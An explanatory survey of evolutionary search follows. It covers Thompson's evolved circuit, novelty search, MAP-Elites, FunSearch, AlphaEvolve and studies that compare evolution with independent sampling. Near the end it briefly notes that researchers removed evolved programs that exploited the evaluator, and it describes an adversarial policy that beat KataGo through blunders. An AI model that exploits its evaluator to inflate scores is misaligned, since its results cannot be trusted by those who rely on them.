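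An arms race can also stop. Smith and Bedau (2000), in *Is Echo a Complex Adaptive System?*, ran Echo thousands of times, often for a million generations. The populations kept settling into simple ecologies in which nearly identical agents all traded the same resource. More mutation increased the variety of genes but not of behaviour.

The agents did find one surprising way to last longer. Successive types contained more of the traded resource in their genes, so they needed more of it to copy themselves. Reproduction was dangerous in this version of Echo because it used up reserves that an agent needed to survive the next tax on its resources. Agents that reproduced less often tended to live longer, and the population grew from about 60 to about 95 as the amount of the resource in their genes rose from five units to nine.

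Smith and Bedau concluded that Echo did not exemplify Holland's theory, since it never produced the varied, layered structures he considered typical of complex adaptive systems. They knew of no other model that did. Their version differed from the one Hraber and colleagues used, and they set the crossover probability to zero in the runs they reported, so those runs did not test the effect of recombination. They saw the result as a reason to revise the model and clarify the theory, not as a refutation of the theory.

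The signalling robots reached a balance for a different reason. In *The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) studied robots that at first turned on their lights at random. Since successful robots gathered around the food, their lights gave away its location, and selection soon favoured robots that lit up less there. But as the light became less informative, robots gained less by suppressing it further. They never stopped signalling completely, and their lights continued to reveal a little about where the food was.

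Strong results in self-play can also hide serious weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a program to defeat KataGo, a Go program that had learned through self-play. It won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, mostly by leading it into a type of blunder that good human players would avoid. Amateurs could beat the attacking program. KataGo's training had not exposed the weakness because its opponents in self-play did not play that way.

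*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar et al., 2026) tested a way to sustain an arms race in Core War, a game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to crash one another. A language model wrote and modified the programs, and each new one had to compete against those from earlier rounds, not just the latest. Over many rounds, the programs performed better against human-written opponents they had not faced in training, but separate runs converged on similar behaviour.

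## Valid solutions that nobody expected

Competition led the hide-and-seek agents to strategies nobody had planned. A search with a fixed fitness function and no opponents can also surprise its designers with valid solutions. These solutions may use physical effects that engineers normally ignore, or be of a kind that is easy to find by chance but that people rarely think of. Sometimes the search succeeds because it kept an unusual candidate that did not yet perform well.

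### Thompson's tone discriminator

Engineers make digital circuits manageable by ignoring most of what the hardware does. A logic gate is a small group of transistors whose output voltage varies continuously, but designers treat it as either 0 or 1. They also divide a circuit into modules that interact only through specified connections, and often add a clock so that signals have time to settle between steps. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), Thompson let a genetic algorithm design a circuit without these restrictions.

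Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that software can rewire. The model, a Xilinx XC6216, had a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Each cell could perform a simple logical function and exchange signals with its four neighbours. He used only a 10-by-10 corner. A string of 1,800 bits set the functions and connections of these 100 cells, so about 10<sup>542</sup> circuits were possible.

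Thompson wanted a circuit that could distinguish two tones, square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz, by keeping its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. The circuit could easily have timed the waves with a clock, but he supplied no clock and no components outside the chip. A cell responds in less than five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

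The population had 50 strings, initially random. The program loaded each string onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the output. The score was the absolute difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The others came from selection, single-point crossover with a probability of 0.7, and mutation of 2.7 bits per string on average. Each test took about five seconds, so the experiment lasted two to three weeks.

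Thompson's earlier attempts failed because the score recorded only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a 0 from a 1, so it did not register small improvements. He also had to calibrate the score so that a circuit that copied its input to its output would get zero. Without this correction, small measurement effects gave such circuits a score that the search could not improve on.

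The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts. By generation 220, the best one was mostly copying its input. By generation 1,100, the output was almost steady for the 1 kHz tone but still copied the other. That behaviour had disappeared by generation 1,400, when the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, with strange waveforms in between. By generation 2,800, the two tones had swapped outputs, which the scoring allowed. The output looked perfect at generation 3,500, but occasional stray spikes remained until around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped the search at generation 5,000.

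Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. About half had no path to the output. He held cells of both kinds at constant values, one after another, and left each one fixed if the circuit still worked as well. The circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he fixed them. Fixing most of these cells caused only stray pulses or a slight delay, but fixing one disrupted the circuit severely, even though no other cell used its output. Thompson suggested that these cells might affect their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

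Later tests left part of the mechanism unexplained. The output responds within 200 billionths of a second after a pulse ends and correctly reflects how long the pulse lasted. But the tests detected no activity inside the circuit during the pulse, so nothing in it appeared to be keeping time. Neither a digital simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced its behaviour.

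Thompson's run gives little support to the building block hypothesis. The strings had become genetically similar before the scores began to rise, and crossover between similar strings changes very little. Mutation therefore probably produced most of the improvement, though Thompson did not report a run without crossover, which would have tested this.

### Whether so fragile a circuit is a solution

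The circuit was less sensitive to temperature than some retellings suggest. Lehman and colleagues, for example, write that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory, but Thompson found that it worked perfectly across the range of temperatures during the search, when the chip's case stayed within about 5°C of 31°C. He then heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. At each extreme, the output for one of the tones became unsteady but was still correct most of the time. Temperature affected the circuit because it changes the speed of electronic components, which was the circuit's only way to measure time.

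The circuit also worked at frequencies that the search had not used. Its output was steady at 5 volts for any frequency above about 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts for any frequency below about 1.6 kHz.

Thompson next loaded the final population onto a different part of the same chip. The previous best circuit lost about 7% of its score, but another circuit came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, the search recovered perfect performance there. The previous best circuit also performed worse on another chip of the same model.

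Whether this circuit counts as a solution depends on its intended use. It distinguished the tones, so the evaluator was not faulty. If the aim was one working circuit in one laboratory, the search achieved it. A manufacturer, however, would need a design that works on every chip of a given model, and the score did not reward that.

Thompson proposed testing each candidate circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit would score well only if it worked on all of them, which would penalize circuits that relied on the quirks of one chip. He warned that this might not work, because no set of tests could include every combination of conditions.

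He also thought that the circuit used much less silicon than a human designer would need for the same task, though he admitted that a genius might prove him wrong. If he was right, some of the saving came from effects that designers avoid because they vary between chips. A circuit required to work on every chip might therefore lose some of that saving.

Research of this kind nearly stopped when Xilinx discontinued the chip, since other manufacturers did not publish how the bits controlled their hardware. Engineers later worked out the bit format of a cheap modern chip. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) evolved an oscillator on that chip, a circuit that produces pulses at a chosen frequency. They copied the best oscillator onto three other chips of the same model. Two gave no measurable output, and the third pulsed at a completely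 different frequency, about 30 kHz.

The oscillator was also sensitive to temperature. When the team heated the original chip to 62°C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude, and then the output stopped. It returned to normal when the chip cooled.

Even a conventional design behaves differently on different chips of the same model. Whitley and colleagues loaded a hand-made oscillator onto four chips, and its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a difference of about 6%. The hand-made circuit still worked on all four, which suggests that the evolved one depended much more on its particular chip. However, this comparison involves only one circuit of each type, and the evolved oscillator was unsteady even on its original chip, where its frequency was sometimes as much as 100 Hz off target.

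*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* presents an evolved tone discriminator, so hardware evolution can solve Thompson's task on a chip other than the one he used.

### Hidden help and hidden faults in software

Designers also tend to overlook details of their software. Babak Hodjat tested a computing platform on the multiplexer problem, in which a program must learn to forward the correct one of several input signals. Lehman and colleagues recount that the search produced solutions that seemed to have too few rules to do the job. The experimenters suspected a scoring error, so they tested a solution on every possible input, and it was right every time. The software evaluated the rules in a fixed order, and the solution relied on that order to work with fewer rules.

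Like Thompson's circuit, this solution depended on its platform, because the same rules could fail if another program evaluated them in a different order. But a programmer can write down the order and reproduce it exactly, which nobody can do with the physical quirks of a chip. Hodjat's team could also check all the cases, while Thompson could only sample the conditions in which his circuit might have to work.

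A search can also overcome a fault that makes its task harder. In 1996, David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to control a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target in mid-air. After they modified the simulator, the search took five times as long. They found that a bug had disabled the arm's main motor, so the arm could not turn directly towards distant targets.

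Researchers accidentally simulated a robot arm with a broken motor, but the arm still reached its targets. It slowly turned its elbow away from the target and then whipped it back, and the inertia turned the whole robot. It repeated this movement until it arrived. The researchers had not wanted a controller for a broken arm, but the solution was valid for the arm they had simulated.

### Solutions that are common in the search space

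People tend to think first of solutions that are easy to explain, while a search is more likely to begin with whatever its random candidates and mutations produce most often. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici saw this difference when they evolved controllers for small physical robots that had to approach a light. Each robot had two light sensors and two wheels with separate motors.

A well-known design for a light-seeking robot comes from Valentino Braitenberg's book *Vehicles*. Each of its two light sensors drives the wheel on the opposite side. If the light is on the left, the right wheel turns faster and the robot steers left, towards the light. Watson and Ficici let the search set the strength of the connections between sensors and wheels, and wanted to know whether it would find Braitenberg's solution.

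The evolved robots reached the light, but often not in the way Braitenberg's design does. Some drove to it backwards, and others spun in loops that gradually carried them there. The researchers found that a very large part of the search space produced spinning. Braitenberg's design took up only a tiny part, because it requires a delicate balance between small turns in each direction.

Suppose 20% of all settings make a robot spin towards a light and 0.1% make it steer there. A population of 100 random candidates would contain about 20 spinners, but it would have less than a one-in-ten chance of containing a robot that steers. Selection could start improving the spinners at once, while a robot that steers would probably have to arise later by mutation.

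A rare solution can still take over if it appears and scores much higher. Here, the search found that spinning, which looks inefficient, was more robust than the standard Braitenberg design. Spinning still worked at high motor speeds, where a robot with Braitenberg's design could not correct its course quickly enough. Spinning robots were also less sensitive to differences in hardware and less likely to get stuck in corners.

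A search is more likely to succeed when more solutions are acceptable, so Thompson recommended leaving some choices open. His score, for example, did not specify which tone should produce the high voltage. Leaving such choices open also makes the search more likely to find a solution its designer did not expect.

A search can also find familiar solutions. In the 1990s, professional designers told Peter Bentley that a computer could not invent even a table. He scored shapes on separate requirements, such as having a flat top, standing upright under a load and being light enough to carry. His program started from random shapes and evolved the usual four-legged table, a table with a small, heavy base, and another with a weight inside it. One of the tables was built and used for nearly two decades.

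Nick Cheney and his colleagues evolved soft-bodied virtual creatures, some of which moved like animals. One crawled like an inchworm, using opposing groups of muscles. Another used stiff material to support long, thin limbs and moved with something like a horse's gallop. Similar physical problems may have favoured similar solutions in computers and in nature. But people noticed the similarities afterwards, and among enough different gaits, some will probably resemble an animal's.

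### The car that came from an alien face

Some solutions are hard to reach because the steps that lead to them do not look like progress. Kenneth Stanley found an example while using Picbreeder, a platform he had helped create for evolving images. Users choose the images they like, and the program makes new ones by mutating and recombining the mathematical functions that generate those images.

Stanley was evolving an image that resembled an alien face. After several rounds of selection, he noticed that the eyes had moved down and looked like the wheels of a car. He soon evolved a recognizable car. He had not set out to make one, and someone choosing images for their likeness to a car would probably have had no reason to keep the alien face.

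This experience gave Stanley the idea for novelty search, which he developed with Joel Lehman. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue that an ambitious goal often makes a poor guide, because a score based on closeness to the goal may not reward the stepping stones that lead there. They compare the problem to a Chinese finger trap, in which pulling directly outward doesn't free the fingers. The person first has to push them together, which seems to make matters worse.

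The same difficulty can arise when a two-legged robot learns to walk. If robots are scored by the distance they cover, the search may at first favour those that throw themselves forward and fall as far as possible. These outscore robots that stay upright briefly but go nowhere, even if the upright ones are closer to a workable gait.

### How novelty search works

Novelty search replaces the fitness function with a measure of how much a candidate's behaviour differs from what the search has already seen. The designer decides how to describe behaviour. For a robot in a maze, the description might be the place where it stops. The program then repeats these steps:

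1. Test each candidate and record its behaviour.
2. Compare this behaviour with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier candidates, and find the k most similar.
3. Calculate the candidate's novelty, which is its average distance from these k neighbours.
4. Add the candidate to the archive if its novelty exceeds a set threshold.
5. Use the most novel candidates as parents of the next generation.

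If d<sub>1</sub> to d<sub>k</sub> are the distances to the nearest neighbours, then:

novelty = (d<sub>1</sub> + d<sub>2</sub> + … + d<sub>k</sub>) / k

Suppose three robots have stopped 1, 2 and 3 metres along a corridor, and k is 2. A new robot's novelty is then its average distance from the two nearest stopping points, using squared distances as Lehman and Stanley did in their maze experiments. A robot that stops at 2 metres has a novelty of (0 + 1) / 2, or 0.5. One that stops at 8 metres has a novelty of (25 + 36) / 2, or 30.5, even if the goal is at the 3-metre mark.

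The goal does not affect which candidates reproduce, but the program still checks whether each one has reached it so that the search can stop. The archive makes the search less likely to return to behaviours it has already explored, which a random walk would often do.

### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley tested the method on simulated robots that had a fixed time to get through a maze. Each robot had six sensors that measured the distance to nearby walls and four that indicated the direction of the goal. A neural network controlled its movements. The networks evolved through NEAT, an algorithm that starts with small networks and gradually adds units and connections.

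The researchers compared three ways of choosing parents. One rewarded robots for stopping close to the goal, another rewarded them for stopping in new places, and the third gave them random scores. Everything else was the same. Both mazes had dead ends near the goal, and in the harder maze a robot had to cross areas with much lower scores to reach the goal. The table shows how many of 40 runs produced a robot that reached the goal within 250,000 evaluations.

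| Basis for selection | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 | 3 |
| Novelty | 40 | 39 |
| Random scores | 21 | 4 |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average, compared with 56,334 for the search that rewarded closeness to the goal. Its successful networks were also simpler, with about 25 connections instead of 67. In the hard maze, novelty search's successful runs took 35,109 evaluations on average, while rewarding closeness worked no better than assigning scores at random.

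The poor result for random scores shows that novelty search did more than try many different networks. But Lehman and Stanley had designed the hard maze so that following the distance to the goal would mislead a search. Novelty search's success in this maze shows that ignoring a misleading score can be better than following it, but is little evidence about problems with informative scores. They also tried a harder control task, a simulated two-legged robot, and novelty search produced robots that walked significantly further than those selected for distance.

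### When being different is not enough

A search for novelty might never find anything useful, because useless behaviours usually far outnumber useful ones. Lehman and Stanley argued that practical tasks limit the number of possible behaviours. A walking robot can move only as its body and the laws of physics permit, and many different networks produce the same behaviour.

They tested how much such limits matter by removing two outer walls from the hard maze. Robots could now leave the maze and score highly for novelty by stopping somewhere new in the empty space outside. Novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and rewarding closeness to the goal succeeded in 2 of 100. The difference was not statistically significant.

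Lehman and Stanley correctly pointed out that conventional search did no better, but the experiment still supports the objection. Novelty search had solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs with the walls in place, so the walls were responsible for most of its success.

Another experiment suggests that the number of measurements used to describe behaviour is not the main problem. Lehman and Stanley put the walls back and recorded each robot's position 200 times during its run, so they described its behaviour with 400 numbers instead of two. Novelty search still found the goal consistently and was not significantly slower. They attribute this partly to NEAT, which starts with small networks and so tends to produce simple behaviours before it reaches the vast number of complicated, aimless ones.

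Novelty search failed in the open maze with only two numbers describing each robot's behavior, yet succeeded in the closed maze with 400. Its success seems to depend on whether a robot can keep being rewarded for novelty without learning anything relevant to the task. A robot could do this in the open maze by leaving it and wandering off in slightly different directions, but in the closed maze it eventually had to learn to get around the walls to reach a new place.

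The description can also leave out too much. Lehman and Stanley divided the maze into grids and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. This made little difference except with the coarsest grids. In the worst case, a four-by-four grid, novelty search still found the goal but needed about 117,000 evaluations on average, roughly three times as many as without a grid.

Describing each robot only by its distance from the goal reduced performance much more than the coarse grids did, and novelty search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs. Two robots can be equally far from the goal but in different parts of the maze, and this description treats them as the same. A robot in a dead end could therefore make another look familiar even if the other was on the right route. The coarse grids did less harm because they grouped only places that were close together.

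Comparing each candidate with a growing archive also takes more and more computation. When the researchers limited the archive to 250 entries and overwrote the oldest, all 40 runs solved the hard maze, in about the same number of evaluations as before.

Designers who use novelty search still need to know which differences are worth exploring, even though they do not need to know which steps lead to a solution. In the maze, they described behaviour by where the robot stopped, which suited the task because the goal was also a place. When the goal is harder to describe, choosing a suitable measure of difference may be as difficult as writing a good fitness function.

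### MAP-Elites and the elbow-walking robot

The program that found the elbow gait used MAP-Elites, a method that preserves different kinds of candidates while still selecting for high scores. The designer chooses a few features in which candidates can differ. A table, such as the table of gaits, has a cell for each combination of those features' values, and each cell keeps the highest-scoring candidate found for that combination.

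MAP-Elites groups candidates into cells by behaviour, so a candidate competes only with others in its cell. Novelty search values a slow gait and a fast one equally if their behaviour is equally unusual. MAP-Elites keeps only the faster one if they belong in the same cell, and keeps both if they don't. In a maze, for example, where each part of the floor has its own cell, MAP-Elites would keep a robot on the right route even if another had stopped much closer to the goal in a dead end.

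Cully and colleagues classified gaits by foot contact to encourage variety, so that a damaged robot would have alternatives. After an injury, the robot would test gaits from the resulting table of gaits in the real world, using the results to choose the next one to try. It could find a working gait in under two minutes.

The team expected the cell for gaits without any foot contact to stay empty. When the search filled it, they watched a video to find out how. MAP-Elites keeps any gait that reaches an empty cell, so the researchers could see that their assumption was wrong. A search that reported only the fastest gait overall might have found and discarded many such oddities.

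The result depended partly on how the evaluator measured contact with the ground. Because the researchers were interested in the robot's regular gait and not its starting position, the evaluator left out the first few tenths of a second of each simulation. The robot could therefore start on its feet, turn over and still get a contact time of zero. If the measurement had included the start, this gait would have belonged in a different cell. Leaving it out was still a sensible way to measure a steady gait, and the robot did walk on its elbows.

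Lehman and colleagues describe another program, called an innovation engine, that evolved images toward many goals at once. It built on images it had already produced and used deep neural networks to rate how interesting the new ones were. The images covered a wide range of recognizable objects and artistic styles.

A program evolved images that neural networks scored, and its creators entered a selection of them in a juried student exhibition at the University of Wyoming. The jury accepted the work and gave it an award. Of all submissions, 35.5% were accepted and 21.3% received awards. Visitors to the museum did not know that a program had evolved the work. The award is evidence that the images had value beyond their neural network scores, although people had chosen which ones to submit.

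## Evolutionary search with language models

The innovation engine used neural networks to rate images that a program had evolved. A language model can instead propose the changes, while an ordinary program computes the scores.

Using a language model to propose changes matters most when the candidates are computer programs. Changing a random character in a program usually breaks it, so researchers who evolved programs had to design the allowed mutations by hand for each problem. A language model has learned from large amounts of human code, so the programs it edits are more likely to run, and its edits often resemble something a programmer might try. Selection still depends on each program's score, however clever the edit looks.

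### FunSearch

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) presented FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system. The user writes an evaluator and a skeleton, a program with one important function missing. The language model writes versions of that function.

One of the team's problems concerned cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points in an n-dimensional grid, with three positions along each dimension, in which no three points lie on a line, counting lines that wrap around the edges. The skeleton starts with no points and repeatedly adds the highest-priority point that does not complete a line. FunSearch evolved only the function that assigns priorities, starting from one that gave every point the same priority.

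In eight dimensions, the search found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before. Only four of 140 runs reached it. Because the result was a short program and not just a list of points, the researchers could read it and derive a simpler construction by hand.

Reading the code helped even more with a related question, roughly how fast the largest cap set grows with each added dimension. FunSearch first raised the lower bound on this growth factor from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed that the program treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically. They restricted the search to symmetric solutions and reached 2.2202, so most of the improvement came after people had understood the first result. The true value could still be much higher, since the upper bound was 2.756.

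FunSearch also found better rules for packing items into bins as they arrive. The common "best fit" rule puts each item in the fullest bin that has room for it. The evolved rules do this only if the item would nearly fill the bin. Otherwise, they usually choose a bin with more space, which avoids leaving gaps too small for later items. In simulated tests with 100,000 items, an evolved rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for best fit.

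### AlphaEvolve's loop

Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, a successor to FunSearch, in 2025. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compares the two systems. FunSearch evolved one function of up to 10 or 20 lines and used millions of samples from a small language model. AlphaEvolve can evolve whole files of up to hundreds of lines, and thousands of samples are enough.

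The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) and the mathematics paper describe a loop with these steps:

1. Draw programs from a database of earlier candidates, favouring those with high scores.
2. Build a prompt from these programs, the problem description, feedback on earlier attempts and any advice from the user.
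3. Have a language model propose an edit to the code.
4. Run the edited program and compute its score.
5. Add the program to the database if it works and ranks high enough, then return to step 1.

The database can use MAP-Elites, with cells defined by features such as program length, or it can divide programs among islands, which are populations that evolve separately. In FunSearch, every island starts with the same program. Every four hours, the system empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island. Islands limit the damage from hitchhiking, because a successful program full of useless code can spread only within its own island until the next restart.

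For most of the mathematical problems, Georgiev and colleagues evolved programs that search for a solution instead of stating one directly. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best mathematical object found so far, and is scored on the best object it finds. One slow call to a language model can therefore lead to millions of quick trials. Early in a run, selection tends to favour programs that explore widely, and later it tends to favour programs that make fine adjustments. The final object may come from a chain of such programs, so no single program contains the whole strategy.

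Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem in a few hours or less, partly because many mathematical problems already come with a number to maximize. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions.

### What remains of Holland's scheme

Like Holland's genetic algorithms, AlphaEvolve keeps a population of candidates and favors high-scoring parents. But its candidates are programs, where the same idea can appear anywhere and be written in many ways. The schema theorem doesn't describe this kind of search, because no template of fixed symbols at fixed positions can match every version of an idea.

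FunSearch also selects parents differently from a roulette wheel. It groups programs that get the same scores on every test input, then picks a group with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the group's score and T is a setting called the temperature. If T is 1, a group that scores one point more than another is 2.7 times as likely to be picked, whether the scores are 5 and 6 or 500 and 501. A roulette wheel would give the second pair almost equal chances. Within a group, FunSearch favours shorter programs.

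Crossover has changed the most. FunSearch puts two programs from the same island in each prompt, labels the lower-scoring one version 0 and the other version 1, and has the model write version 2. FunSearch does not cut the parent programs or swap their pieces, and the new program need not contain a line from either. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the model as both a mutation and a crossover operator.

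They found that two programs in the prompt worked better than one, and that adding more brought diminishing returns. The model may be combining ideas from both parents, as Holland's hypothesis would suggest. But the labels show which program is better, so the model could be extending the change from one version to the next without combining anything. A version of Jones's test that replaces one parent with an unrelated program could help distinguish these explanations.

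Several open-source systems follow AlphaEvolve's design, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve. Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) explain in *CODEEVOLVE* why ordinary crossover works poorly in such systems. Their model changes a program by replacing part of its code. To cross two programs, it would have to find parts of both that do compatible jobs and merge them, which is very error-prone. CodeEvolve instead shows the model one parent to edit and several other programs as "inspirations". It matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

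Price's equation still applies, because it does not depend on how parents produce offspring. If a model writes every program from scratch, offspring inherit nothing from their parents, and the covariance between parents' reproduction and offspring's scores is zero. We can therefore measure how much inheritance contributes by comparing an evolutionary search with repeated attempts from scratch.

### The matrix multiplication result

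AlphaEvolve's best-known discovery is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 64 for the usual method. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method at two levels multiplies 4-by-4 matrices with 49. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, calls AlphaEvolve's result the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm for this case in 56 years.

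Shmuel Winograd had already published a method in 1968 that also takes 48 multiplications for this size, but it requires that a × b equal b × a. This is true of numbers but not of matrices, so nobody can apply his method to large matrices by treating their blocks as single entries. AlphaEvolve's method has no such restriction, which makes it comparable to Strassen's.

In June 2025, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic improved AlphaEvolve's algorithm by transforming it into one that uses only rational coefficients. The new version still takes 48 multiplications but no longer needs complex numbers to multiply real matrices.

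### Successes and failures on 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and reported its failures as well as its successes. It matched the best known solution in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short of published results in others.

One success concerned Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. The aim is to make such a set as small as possible in a finite space, where each coordinate is a remainder after division by a prime p. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most p<sup>3</sup>/4 + 7p<sup>2</sup>/8 − 1/8 points for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. For p = 101, that is at most 266,501 of the space's 1,030,301 points. Two other Google systems then proved the formula and formally verified the proof. The improvement was small because the best earlier bound had the same first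 two terms.

The related problem of Nikodym sets required more human work. AlphaEvolve's construction in three dimensions was too complicated to analyse easily. The mathematicians simplified it by hand, added ideas from probability, and obtained a construction better than both AlphaEvolve's and the previous best.

AlphaEvolve did best when the score rose smoothly as candidates approached a solution. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better than the obvious score, the number that touch, because it also rewarded near misses. Thompson found the same with his circuit.

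Experts in a problem always got much better results from AlphaEvolve than other users did, and an insightful suggestion in the prompt nearly always helped. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics", but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

### New Zarankiewicz numbers

Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, used OpenEvolve to study Zarankiewicz numbers. A Zarankiewicz number is the largest number of ones that a grid of zeros and ones can hold without containing a certain pattern. In the version they studied, no three rows and three columns may have ones at all nine places where they cross.

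The team established three of these numbers for the first time: 116 for an 11-by-21 grid, 121 for 11 by 22, and 132 for 12 by 22. Other mathematicians had already proved that no valid grid of these sizes could have more ones, so finding one with that many settled each case. The team also gave lower bounds for 41 other sizes. Each size cost about $15 to $30.

The three exact values are the strongest part of the result. For the other 41 sizes, the team knew of no published lower bounds, so any valid grid would have set a record. When they ran the search on seven sizes with known answers, it matched the answer for only four, so some of the 41 new bounds are probably below the true values.

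Seven of the programs behind these results reached the best possible value, including the four for sizes with known answers. Of these seven, two did little more than print a finished grid, two built grids from rows that repeat the same pattern with a shift, and three removed some of the 1s from a starting grid and then put back as many as the rule allowed.

### What changes during a run

A final score doesn't show whether a search found a new algorithm or just adjusted the numbers in an old one. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four systems on 16 tasks and had a language model sort every edit into one or more of nine types. On a sample of 200 edits, the model's labels exactly matched a person's 74.5% of the time.

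The most common edits adjusted numerical settings. Changes to a program's structure or efficiency were less common but more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines added during the runs were exact copies of lines the search had deleted earlier. This repetition happens because the search keeps little record of the past, and a prompt that shows only a few programs leaves out some of what the search has already tried.

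Improvement also took few steps. In runs of 100 iterations, the best program was typically six edits away from the starting program on mathematical tasks and four on programming-contest tasks. Most of the other edits did not lead to further improvement.

Programs with higher public scores did not always do better on new tests. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the contest programs on private test cases. On one problem, OpenEvolve's changes raised the rating by 1,606 points, while ShinkaEvolve's lowered it by 1,610 even though they had raised the public score.

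### Evolution compared with independent sampling

The simplest alternative to evolution is to give a language model the task description many times, score each program it writes, and keep the best. If this works as well as evolution, the database, parents and islands do not improve the results.

Researchers often report only one to three runs when they compare evolutionary strategies, so their rankings may be largely luck. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, tested three strategies on five tasks using the same language model, GPT-5 mini. They ran each strategy 40 times on each task, with 200 iterations per run. On Cloudcast, a task about sending data cheaply between cloud servers, the strategy EvoX came last when each strategy had one run and first when each had 40.

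The same team then compared the three strategies with 8,000 independent samples per task. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons were unfair because they counted candidate programs, and that a fairer unit is the token, the short piece of text that a language model reads or writes. An evolutionary prompt includes earlier programs, so each candidate used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens. An independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000, so sampling allowed nearly six times as many attempts for the same number of tokens.

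The table shows the best score from evolutionary search divided by the best score from sampling, after the team removed programs that had exploited the evaluator. Each range covers the three strategies. The last column repeats the comparison using Claude Haiku 4.5 on the two mathematical tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the others.

| Task | Equal number of programs | Equal tokens | Equal tokens, other model |
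|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn (spreading points in a triangle) | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 |
| Cloudcast | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 | 1.53–1.59 |
| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.15–1.25 |
| PRISM (scheduling language-model servers) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.06–1.15 |

When both methods used GPT-5 mini and the same number of tokens, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 pairings of task and strategy, and sampling came out slightly ahead in one. Evolution won by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem. On three of the tasks, the last doubling of the number of samples raised the score by less than half a percent, so sampling could have scored almost as well with half the tokens.

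Counting tokens reduced evolution's average advantage from 9% to 7%, a smaller change than the paper's title suggests. In the worst case, removing exploits cut an apparent fivefold advantage to 2%. On most of these tasks, evolution had only a small advantage even when sampling used far less compute.

Smith found something similar with a different kind of loop, in which a language model stated a hypothesis, wrote code, tested it and reconsidered. Seven of ten versions failed to beat repeated sampling from the same model on a problem in DNA analysis. Smith preregistered the comparison, which makes the negative result more credible, but tested only one problem, and the loop did not keep an evolving population.

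### The case for evolution

The best reply is that the token comparison had to stop when the samples ran out, and by then evolution had used only about a fifth of its recorded runs. Evolution's scores were still rising, while those from sampling had almost levelled off. Oved and colleagues therefore treat their margins as lower bounds on evolution's advantage.

The margins also depend on the language model, so results from one model can't establish whether evolution is better in general. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution's average advantage on the three systems tasks was 30% at equal tokens. Its advantage on Cloudcast was more than 50% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but almost zero with GPT-5 mini.

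A grid with 115 ones would be less than 1% worse than Bhan and colleagues' grid with 116, but it would have left the exact Zarankiewicz number unknown. When the aim is a new record, most of the value may come from the last fraction of a percent, where sampling had largely stopped producing gains.

Assumpção and colleagues also removed parts of CodeEvolve one at a time and found that its best results depended on the parts working together. This supports the design as a whole, but it doesn't show what sampling could achieve with the same number of tokens.

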